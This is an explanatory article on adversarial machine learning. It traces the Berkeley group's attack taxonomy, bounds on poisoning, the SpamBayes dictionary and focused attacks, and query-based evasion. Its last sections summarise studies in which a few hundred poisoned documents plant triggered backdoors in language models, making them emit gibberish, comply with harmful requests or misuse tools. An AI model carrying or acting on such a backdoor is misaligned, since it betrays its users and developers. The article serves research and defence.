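# The 2008 Berkeley paper "Open Problems in the Security of Learning" and its research agenda

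## The 2008 paper and the work it grew from

*Open Problems in the Security of Learning* (2008) is a position paper about machine learning when someone wants the learning to go wrong, a field now called adversarial machine learning. Barreno, Bartlett and six colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for a workshop on security and artificial intelligence. By then, machine learning had become valuable for catching spam, viruses and network break-ins, which gave spammers and intruders a reason to attack the learning itself. The group proposed three lines of research: finding bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learning system, working out how useful various capabilities are to an attacker, and developing techniques for learning securely.

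### Learning, and how an adversary upsets it

A spam filter has all the parts that matter here. Its maker starts with emails that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. These emails and their labels are the training data. An algorithm, the learner, uses them to produce a rule for labelling new mail, called the classifier. A simple learner might count how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and its classifier would then score a new message by the words in it.

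A classifier can err in two ways. In security work "positive" means harmful, so a legitimate email that lands in the junk folder is a false positive, and a spam message that reaches the inbox is a false negative.

The mathematics of training is short. As Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set it out, the learner has a family F of possible classifiers and picks the one with the smallest total loss on the training data:

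f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an email, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is a loss function, normally zero when the classifier's answer f(xᵢ) matches the label and positive when it does not. The formula does not include the future email that the finished filter will have to sort, so training relies on the stationarity assumption, which is that future data follow the same probability distribution as the training data. If that holds, and the learner has not simply memorised its examples, a low training loss is a fair guide to a low loss later.

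People's mail changes over the years, which strains the stationarity assumption even without an adversary. An adversary breaks it on purpose. A spammer can rewrite tomorrow's messages so that they no longer resemble the spam in the training set. If the filter retrains on the mail it receives, the spammer can also send messages today solely to distort the next version of the filter. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) described the study of learning under broken stationarity as "the crux of the secure learning problem". He used the term "algorithm for secure learning" for a learning algorithm that still succeeds under such conditions.

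Many security systems retrain repeatedly on new data that their own classifiers have labeled. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that this lets a system adapt to changing conditions but also gives an adversary repeated chances to steer it. If the steering is gradual, the defender may have trouble noticing it.

The Berkeley group followed standard security practice and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. In many of the cases Barreno considered, the attacker also knows some or all of the training data, or at least its distribution. How much the attacker controls the data is a separate question. A spammer writes the message, but the recipient may label it, so it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the labels. Barreno wrote that if the attacker has arbitrary control over all of the data, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything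 useful, and he concentrated on the cases between full control and none.

### The 2006 taxonomy

The 2006 paper, presented at a computer security symposium in Taipei, uses a network intrusion detector as its running example. The detector watches traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. The authors use "attack" only for attacks on the learner, and "intrusion" for the activity the learner is meant to detect. They then sort attacks along three axes.

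The first axis is influence. A causative attack, which most people would now call poisoning, changes what the learner learns through some control over the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes the finished classifier or analyses it offline and exploits what they find, without influencing training. Barreno considered causative attacks more distinctive, since many kinds of system perform badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns from data can end up with a wrong model because of them.

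The second axis, specificity, is a continuous scale. At the targeted end, the attacker cares about one input or a handful, such as a particular virus. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker will accept any error of the right sort.

The third is the security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

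Influence and security violation together define four main classes of attack. Barreno's thesis illustrates each class with targeted and indiscriminate versions of a hypothetical attack on an intrusion detector.

| Class | What the attacker does | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Sends harmless traffic that resembles a new virus, so that the retrained detector lets the virus through | One particular virus file | Any of several files that could carry the same payload |
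| Causative availability | Sends attack traffic that resembles legitimate traffic while the defender is collecting training data, so that the retrained detector blocks legitimate traffic | One protocol or destination | A large part of all legitimate traffic |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguises an intrusion, for instance by reordering or encrypting its contents, so that the detector misses it | One chosen intrusion | Whichever intrusion gets through |
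| Exploratory availability | Sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that the detector blocks that machine | One chosen victim | Any convenient machine, or many in turn |

The definition of availability changed between the two documents. The 2006 paper counts both false negatives and false positives, and describes availability attacks as the broader class. Barreno's thesis says that they cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". If an attacker makes a filter pass every message, including spam, the filter is useless, so the attack falls under availability by the 2006 wording. But the filter has blocked no legitimate mail, so the attack fits more naturally under integrity in the thesis. Barreno's version is tidier because it ties each kind of violation to one kind of error. It also fits the group's own experiments. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert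 Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had made the SpamBayes filter useless by getting it to reject legitimate mail, with access to only 1% of its training messages.

Even so, the two violations are not always distinct in practice. The 2006 paper observed that an attacker might flood an intrusion detector with errors to make the administrator switch it off, which would let every later intrusion through.

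Barreno's thesis also uses the three axes to model attacks formally as games. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the data that the classifier will label. This procedure may use the training data and the trained classifier. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the training data. After both sides have chosen, the learner trains, the classifier labels the new data, and each side adds up its costs. The influence axis therefore determines which choices each side can make, and the other two axes determine the costs. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the defender's losses come almost entirely from false negatives on one small class of inputs. Barreno generally assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. He concedes that real costs are rarely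 so symmetrical, but adopts the assumption because it makes the games easier to analyse.

### Five research directions, and a second list

Barreno and colleagues closed the 2006 paper with the directions that they considered most promising. There were five.

1. Information. How much does it matter to keep things secret from the adversary? If the adversary knows everything about the system, are all exploratory attacks trivial? If the adversary knows nothing, which attacks are still possible?
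2. Arms races. Spam filters had already been through several rounds of attack and counter-attack. Can systems that learn continuously avoid this, and can game theory suggest a strategy for retraining safely?
3. Quantitative measurement. Can anyone measure what an attack does? With such a measure, designers could compare the security of different algorithms and calculate risk from the probability of an attack and the damage it would do.
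4. Security proofs. Is there a bound on the information that a learner leaks? If so, the same bound would limit how accurately the adversary could reconstruct the learner's current state.
5. Detecting adversaries. Attacks have side effects, such as drift or unusual patterns in the data. When do these give the adversary away?

In May 2008, five months before the workshop, Barreno ended his thesis with his own list of open questions. He wanted a general framework for measuring how much effort an attack takes and how well a defence works. Most of his other questions concerned information, and the sharpest came from a comparison with cryptography. In a good cryptosystem, keeping one key secret fully protects the message. Barreno asked whether hiding the training data, or the features the classifier uses, would make an attacker's task prohibitively hard in the same way, or whether it would only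 be security through obscurity, which slows attackers down but gives no assurance. He also called for ways to measure the value of information.

Some of his questions concerned other aspects of secrecy. A hospital's spam filter trained on staff email may hold medical information in its internal state, so an attacker might want that state rather than a way to get spam through. Attackers also have secrets to protect, since an attack may need time to take effect and may leave traces that identify them. His last question was whether a filter trained on one user's mail is better at resisting targeted attacks, and one trained on everybody's mail is better at resisting indiscriminate attacks. He suspected so but had no conclusive evidence.

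### The authors and the workshop

Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar wrote the 2006 paper. All but Sears also worked on the 2008 paper, joined by Peter Bartlett, Fuching Jack Chi, Benjamin Rubinstein and Udam Saini. Tygar chaired Barreno's thesis committee and Joseph sat on it, while Chi and Saini had collaborated on the research behind the thesis. Nelson and Rubinstein were still working towards doctorates, and both stayed with the subject, Nelson in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) and Rubinstein in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*. Everyone on the 2008 paper except Bartlett had also worked on the SpamBayes attack.

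Bartlett was the group's learning theorist and Rubinstein's advisor. Bounds are standard in learning theory, but there is little evidence that the new paper emphasized them because of him. He had already been thanked for discussions in the 2006 paper, which also contained a bound.

"Open Problems in the Security of Learning" appeared at the first ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec), held in Alexandria, Virginia, on 27 October 2008. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists seven ordinary papers, two keynotes and two position papers in its entry for the workshop, *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008). The Berkeley paper, at eight pages, was the longer of the position papers; Rachel Greenstadt and Jacob Beal wrote the other, on "cognitive security" for personal devices. Judging by the titles, much of the programme was about using learning or data mining to detect malware,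 analyse worms or stop flooding attacks on a network, while the Berkeley group asked what happens when someone attacks the detector itself.

### The three directions of 2008

"Open Problems in the Security of Learning," a position paper, starts from the observation that more powerful attacks on learning become possible as more applications use machine learning to make decisions in the presence of adversaries. Its abstract then gives one sentence to each of the three research directions. It describes bounds on adversarial influence as important for understanding what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system. It calls for studying adversarial capabilities because an attack's success depends largely on the attacker's information and influence. For the third direction, technologies for secure learning, it suggests lines of research into techniques that hold up in adversarial environments.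 The paper aimed to foster discussion. The more detailed questions described above come from the 2006 paper and Barreno's thesis.

The abstract does not link these three directions to the five of 2006, so matching the two lists is a matter of interpretation, though some matches are easy. "Information", which in 2006 concerned what the adversary knows, became the study of adversarial capabilities, which also covers what the adversary controls. Arms races and the detection of adversaries both concern what a defender should do, so they fit under techniques for secure learning. This third direction is also the loosest, because there is no obvious point at which anyone could declare it met, whereas a researcher can prove or fail to prove a bound.

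Researchers need a quantitative measure of an attack's damage both to state a limit on the attacker's influence and to compare a well-informed attacker with an ignorant one.

"Security proofs" calls for a bound on the information that leaks from the learner to the adversary. Because it involves a bound, it can be mistaken for the forerunner of the first direction of 2008, which concerns the adversary's influence on the learner. A limit on leakage would tell a defender how much an attacker can learn by probing, so the item fits better with the study of capabilities. None of the five items directly addresses how far an attacker can push a learner. The closest ancestor of that question is in the body of the 2006 paper, which presents a small mathematical model of a causative attack and derives the least effort the attacker would need.

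## How far an attacker can change what is learned

As their first research direction, Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) proposed finding bounds on adversarial influence. A bound can show that no learner can stay accurate once the attacker controls a certain share of the data or, more encouragingly for the defender, that an attacker needs at least a certain amount of effort to change what a particular learner learns. In 2008 the Berkeley group had an example of each.

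### Kearns and Li's limit

The bad news came from Michael Kearns and Ming Li, whose theorem the group cited in 2006. They worked in a standard model called PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), where a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a classifier whose error rate on new data is at most ε. Kearns and Li let an attacker write a share β of the training examples, labels included. They proved that the attacker can in general prevent success if

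β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error rate of 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, so the attacker's share has to stay below about 4.8%.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose one newsletter makes up a share ε of all mail, and the learner can tell whether it is spam only from the labels. Correctly labelled copies make up (1 − β)ε of the training set, and the attacker uses the whole share β for copies with the wrong label. When β = (1 − β)ε, right and wrong labels are equally common, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every copy, so its error rate is ε. Solving for β gives the formula, β = ε/(1 + ε).

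*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that the bound is tight for some classes of learners, so those learners can cope with any smaller share. In general, though, staying below the limit is necessary but not sufficient. If an attacker controls 1% of the data, the formula rules out only error rates below about 1%. Yet Barreno reported that this share was enough to ruin SpamBayes. The theorem limits how well the best possible learner can do, and learners in actual use may do far worse.

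### Dragging a sphere

A small model that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006 gave a somewhat encouraging result. The learner is an outlier detector. It draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training data, accepts the points inside as normal and flags the rest as suspicious. It then retrains on the points it has accepted, which moves the centre. The attacker wants to shift the sphere until it covers G, an intrusion that initially lies outside it.

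The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and supplies all the data. The detector discards points outside the sphere, so the best place for an attack point is on the surface, where the line from the centre to G crosses it. The attacker then only has to choose how many points to add in each round.

Let Mᵢ be the total number of attack points after round i. If the attacker adds Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁ points at distance R from the current mean, the mean moves by R(Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁)/Mᵢ, which equals R(1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ). In the first round there are no earlier points to hold the mean back, so a single point moves it by a full radius. Adding up T rounds and dividing by R gives the displacement in radii:

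D = T − Σᵢ Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ, with i running from 2 to T

The attacker wants the ratios in this sum to be small. But they multiply to 1/M, where M is the total number of points used, and when positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. There are T − 1 ratios, so each should be M^(−1/(T−1)). Hence

D ≤ T − (T − 1) · M^(−1/(T−1))

and, rearranged for the attacker's effort,

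M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

Moving the sphere three radii in four rounds therefore takes 3³ = 27 points. The attacker adds one point, then two, six and 18, tripling the total each time. A fifth round reduces the number of points needed to 16. An attacker with unlimited time adds one point per round, which moves the sphere by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … radii and passes three radii at the eleventh point. As the number of rounds grows, the bound falls towards e^(D−1), where e is about 2.718. For three radii that is about 7.4, which no attacker can reach because it assumes fractions of a point. Adding a million points in the first round would still move the sphere by only one radius, and would make it harder to move in every later round.

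These costs are tiny because the detector starts with no honest data. If N honest points are already in place, the k-th attack point moves the centre by at most 1/(N + k) of a radius. Over M points this adds up to less than ln((N + M)/N), so

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 honest points, moving the sphere one radius takes about 1,718 attack points, and moving it three radii takes about 19,100. The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance and in direct proportion to the number of honest points. To move the sphere one radius, the attacker must therefore supply about 63% of all the data, however many honest points there are.

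The model assumes that no honest data arrive once the attack has begun, although the authors suggested adding some in every round as an extension. It also assumes that the detector never forgets old points, and a detector that did would be easier to move. Finally, it assumes that nobody monitors the detector. Once the sphere has moved more than two radii, it no longer overlaps its starting position, so the detector would flag all the traffic it used to accept, and an administrator would presumably notice. The authors called the learner naive and chose it because they could solve it exactly.

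### Breakdown points and influence functions

To measure influence more generally, the group looked to robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. Statisticians in this field assume that most of the data come from a known model and a small fraction from an unknown source. To be safe, they treat that source as an adversary, which made the field well suited to secure learning.

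One measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For example, the mean and median of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are both 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with a million, the mean jumps to about 200,000 but the median stays at 12. A single bad value can move the mean of any dataset arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The attacker would have to replace half the data to do the same to the median.

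The influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination shifts the estimate, depending on where the bad data lie. The shift in the mean grows without limit as the bad point moves further away, while the shift in the median is bounded because it depends only on which side of the median the point is on.

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a learner should ideally have a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. They thought these measures could help find weaknesses in existing systems and choose between possible replacements. They also cited 2004 work by Christmann and Steinwart suggesting that some common loss functions, combined with a penalty on complicated classifiers, already give a bounded influence function.

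A bounded effect can still be large. An attacker who controls 40% of the data cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but can push it up to the 83rd percentile of the honest values. The sphere has a similar weakness. The detector rejects distant points, so no single point can move the sphere far, but the attacker succeeds by adding points repeatedly.

### Certificates, and the price of being a target

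A certificate is a bound that a defender can compute. It guarantees that an error rate or a prediction cannot change by more than a stated amount under a stated attack. By 2017, researchers were certifying the overall error of learners trained on poisoned data. The general approach is to filter out outliers and then calculate the worst loss an attacker could cause with a given share of points that pass the filter. The result depends heavily on the filter. For example, if the filter judges outliers by their distance from the mean of the training data, the attacker can shift the mean first.

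Other certificates protect single predictions. In a method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 80 of 101 classifiers label a message spam and 21 label it legitimate, 29 poisoned examples can at worst reduce the vote to 51 against 50, so the defender can certify that adding any 29 examples will not change the answer.

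How good could any such defence be? Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, answered this for an attacker who may replace a share β of the training examples and who knows which input the classifier will face. The learner does not know. If some classifier in the learner's family makes no errors on honest data, the lowest error rate that the learner can guarantee is proportional to

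(VC dimension of the family) × β

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, some spam filters give messages the same scores and differ only in the threshold above which they call a message spam. These filters can give a single message either label, but they can never call the lower-scoring of two messages spam and the higher-scoring one legitimate, so their VC dimension is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3.

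The newsletter example helps explain why flexibility can increase the error rate so much. Suppose 50 unrelated newsletters each make up a share β of all mail, and the family is flexible enough to label each one separately. An attacker who does not know which newsletter will arrive can corrupt the examples of only roughly one of them, which causes an error rate of about β. An attacker who knows can pick the right one every time, so all 50 are vulnerable and the error rate is about 50β.

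This is discouraging for realistic classifiers. A linear filter that weights each of 1,000 words has a VC dimension of 1,001, so the guarantee is weak unless the poisoned share is well below one in a thousand. However, the theorem describes the worst case, and real email may be less vulnerable than the distribution that Hanneke and colleagues constructed for their proof. For most inputs, their learner also certifies that replacing about a share β of the examples will not change its prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong.

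An attack can do more damage when no classifier in the family is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues found that, for any learner that makes no random choices, there is a case where an attack raises the learner's error rate to at least twice that of the best classifier in the family.

Researchers have since extended certificates to backdoors, where poisoned examples teach a model to misbehave only when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that a defender will detect a poisoned example if the trigger exceeds a certain size. For smaller triggers there is only experimental evidence, and in those experiments it was hard to make the attacks work.

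### A fixed share or a fixed number?

The limits of Kearns and Li and of Hanneke and colleagues depend on the attacker's share of the data, and so does the amount of poisoned data needed to move the sphere once honest data are in place. If the same were true of large language models, they would be hard to poison, because developers first train them on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

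Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

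The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The team found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also tested fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on a smaller dataset. In these tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

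This is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns attacks that raise the overall error rate. To do that, an attacker has to outnumber the honest examples of some common input. An attacker planting a backdoor doesn't need to raise the overall error rate, and has almost no honest examples to outnumber because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in honest text. The model can be as accurate as before on everything else.

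Anthropic's own summary limits the 2025 result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested was small compared with leading systems, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably argues that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a leading model something as complicated as stealing data.

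Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly supported the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, at least in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a model with 4 billion parameters secretly misuse software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but attacks often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. The 2025 study also found a threshold in the number of examples, but a lower one.

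Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They attribute this to the name and the task always appearing together in the poisoned lists, so that training on those lists alone doesn't link German to the name. The clean lists show the task without the name, which lets the model learn the link. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the clean data helped this attack work, whereas in the sphere model every honest point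 makes the attacker's job harder.

Whether a backdoor survives later training is less settled. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer. The models could still carry out an attacker's command when they met the trigger, and the larger ones did so more often. Most of these experiments poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish backdoor needed a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect, which suggests that more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data.

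*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with size. Its poison made models favour one name over another, with no hidden trigger. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Both trends may be real, since the two studies used very different kinds of poison.

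For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the share of training data that is poisoned still matters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted various shares of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If the training objective responded smoothly to the poison, that power would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured power was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training, so there is not yet a single formula for the damage from a given share.

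## What an attacker's knowledge and access are worth

The second research direction that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2008 was to investigate the value of two kinds of adversarial capability, information and influence. The abstract prescribes no particular experiments, but valuing a capability means comparing attackers who differ only in that capability. For instance, if two spammers each get 100 messages into the training data and only one knows what the victim's mail looks like, the difference in the damage they do is the value of that knowledge.

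### Knowledge and control

An attacker may know the learning algorithm, the features it uses, the training data or the target, which is the input the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker may separately control some of the training examples, their labels, or the queries sent to the finished classifier. A thief with a copy of the training data knows all of it without controlling any, while a spammer can add to training data they have never seen. Queries are harder to categorize, because the attacker controls them but gains only knowledge from them.

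Researchers often assume a worst-case attacker and don't compare the damage that attackers with less knowledge could do. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, assumes that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the exact training data. It describes the second assumption as generally unrealistic and suggests that a real attacker could use similar data instead. Worst-case results are useful to a defender, but they don't show how much of the damage depends on the attacker's knowledge.

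In his thesis, Barreno suggested three sources of data on how much information helps an attacker or defender. The first was the group's attack on SpamBayes, which worked better the more the attacker knew. The second was the number of queries needed to reverse-engineer a classifier. The third, for the defender, was how much a learner improves with more training examples.

### How an attacker moves a word's score

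In the main SpamBayes experiments, the attacker knows the algorithm but has not seen the victim's mail. The attacker writes the body of each attack message but cannot choose its headers or its label. The victim correctly marks the messages as spam and trains the filter on them.

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and notes only whether a word is present. Each word then gets a raw spam score:

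s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word seen only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word seen only in spam scores 1.

Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a rare word appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If the victim then trains on 100 attack messages that contain it, the word appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, so s is about 0.0196, while h is still 10 in 5,000, or 0.002. The score becomes

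0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.002) ≈ 0.91

A more common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, starts at about 0.02. The same 100 attack messages raise its score only to about 0.34, so the word still counts as a sign of legitimate mail. A word reaches the neutral score of 0.5 when it is as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail, which takes about 10 attack messages for the rare word and about 200 for the common one. As with Kearns and Li's limit, the effect of the attack depends on how many honest examples it competes with, and a rare word has few.

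SpamBayes averages a word's raw score with a neutral 0.5, which by default carries the weight of one message, so that a rare word that appeared once by chance doesn't dominate the verdict. This safeguard hardly hinders the attack, because the attacker's rare word still scores about 0.90.

SpamBayes judges a new message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the combined score is 0.15 or less, spam if the score is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. The group considered an unsure verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam verdict, because the user has to sort those messages by hand.

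Nelson pointed out that although rare words are the easiest to corrupt, any given one is unlikely to appear in the victim's next message. An attacker who cannot guess which rare words will appear can include them all.

### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack uses this idea by including an entire word list in every attack message. Nelson and colleagues tested it on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate emails, built from the energy company Enron's mail with spam added. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used tenfold cross-validation, in which they split each inbox into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

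The 2008 paper reported that with 1% of the training messages, an attacker using a list of common words from Usenet, an online discussion network, could get 36% of legitimate mail misclassified. Nelson's thesis gives results for four word lists, each with 101 attack messages:

| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common Usenet words | 37% |
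| The 25,000 most common Usenet words | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The rows of this table differ only in what the attacker knows about the victim's vocabulary and how many words the attacker uses. In this experiment, the longer Usenet list did twice the damage of the dictionary with slightly fewer words, because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The shorter Usenet list did as much damage as the dictionary with about a quarter of the words, so the attacker could send much shorter messages.

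The attacker controlled a larger share of the training data than the 1% figure suggests. The group noted that at 2% of the messages, the dictionary attack contained seven times as many tokens as the original inbox. At 1%, the attacker would therefore have supplied more than three-quarters of all the tokens. SpamBayes doesn't limit how many word scores a single message can affect, so an attacker who controls one message can influence nearly 100,000 scores.

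### The focused attack

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email and can guess some of its words. The group's example was a company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The company might know the competitor's name, products and staff, and perhaps the template such bids follow.

The 2008 paper tested this on 20 target emails and inboxes of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets. Nelson later ran 35 attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% of the training data under the attacker's control, and recorded the verdicts on the targets:

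| Share of the target's words known | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The value of extra knowledge depends on the attacker's goal. Knowing half the words in a target message is enough to keep almost every target from being classed as legitimate, so knowing more helps little if the attacker is content with "unsure". If the attacker needs the message to land in the spam folder, knowing 90% of the words instead of 50% more than triples the success rate.

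Partial knowledge works so well because the words in the target that the attacker guesses rise sharply in score. The words the attacker misses fall slightly, because the filter has now seen more spam without them, but not enough to cancel the rise.

The exact values are less reliable than the trend. With inboxes of 10,000 messages, Barreno found that an attacker who knew half the words changed the verdict on every target and sent 75% of them to spam, compared with 23% in the table. In the 2008 paper, 100 attack messages in an inbox of 5,000 succeeded 32% of the time when the attacker had an even chance of guessing each word. In Nelson's later runs, 101 messages in an inbox of 10,000 succeeded over 90% of the time, but he had changed the method to give the attacker a fixed share of the words and had dropped targets of 100 tokens or fewer. He considered the newer results more accurate, but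 the values change so much with the set-up that they are hard to apply to other filters.

Nelson and colleagues also modeled the attacker's knowledge as a list of probabilities, one for each word, that the word will appear in the next legitimate message. Adding a word to an attack message generally raises that word's score and doesn't change other words' scores, so an extra word rarely weakens the attack. If messages can be of any length, the best attack is therefore to include every word, whatever the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the target message exactly can do equally well against it with only the words it contains. In this model, knowledge makes the attack shorter, so it takes fewer resources and is harder to spot, but it doesn't make the strongest possible attack any stronger. The group left the best attack of limited length, which is the realistic case, to future work.

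### Control over labels

All these attack messages are labeled as spam, but Nelson also examined what happens if the attacker can get messages into the training data labeled as legitimate. He gave harmless-looking messages the headers of a particular spammer, reasoning that some users would not bother to mark them as spam. SpamBayes normally missed about 10% of that spammer's mail, but it missed more than 80% once these messages made up 1% of the training data.

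When the victim labelled the same sort of messages as spam, errors on ordinary spam rose only to nearly 15%, even in larger attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures cover different mail, but it suggests that influence over labels greatly helps an attacker who wants spam delivered. An attacker who only wants legitimate mail blocked does not need that influence.

### Buying knowledge with queries

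An attacker who cannot change the training data may still be able to test the trained classifier. A spammer can open a webmail account, send variants of a message to it and see which ones reach the inbox. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many test messages a spammer needs to find one that gets through and serves the spammer nearly as well as the original.

To make this precise, let x* be the input that the attacker would like to use but the classifier blocks. Changing it to x costs

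A(x) = Σ c_d · |x_d − x*_d|

where x_d is the value of feature d, and c_d is how much the attacker minds changing that feature. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost at which any input gets through. The attacker wants an accepted input that costs at most 1 + ε times this minimum, using as few queries as possible.

Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers by working out where the boundary between accepted and blocked inputs lies. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any classifier for which either the blocked or the accepted inputs form a convex set. Such a set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers and the spherical outlier detector of 2006 both meet this condition.

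Suppose the blocked inputs form the convex set. With two features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around x*, and each of its four corners changes one feature in one direction as far as C allows. With D features there are 2D corners, and the attacker queries them all. If one gets through, the attacker has an evading input of cost C. If the classifier blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked set is convex, so no input costing C or less can get through. The attacker learns whether the minimum cost lies above or below C and can repeat the test with a larger or smaller C.

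The number of rounds is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

where C⁻ and C⁺ are the highest and lowest values that the minimum could have at the start. With 1,000 features, starting values that differ by a factor of 1,000 and a tolerance of 10%, this comes to seven rounds, or at most 14,000 queries. A refined version of the search needs a number of queries on the order of L + √L · D. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, which is 1,000 in this example.

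By contrast, mapping the entire boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. The attacker avoids this because a single good input is enough. Thousands of classifiers might fit the answers so far and disagree about most other inputs, but this doesn't matter as long as they all accept the input the attacker has found. For these classifiers, keeping the boundary secret is therefore nothing like keeping a cryptographic key secret, the comparison Barreno had raised.

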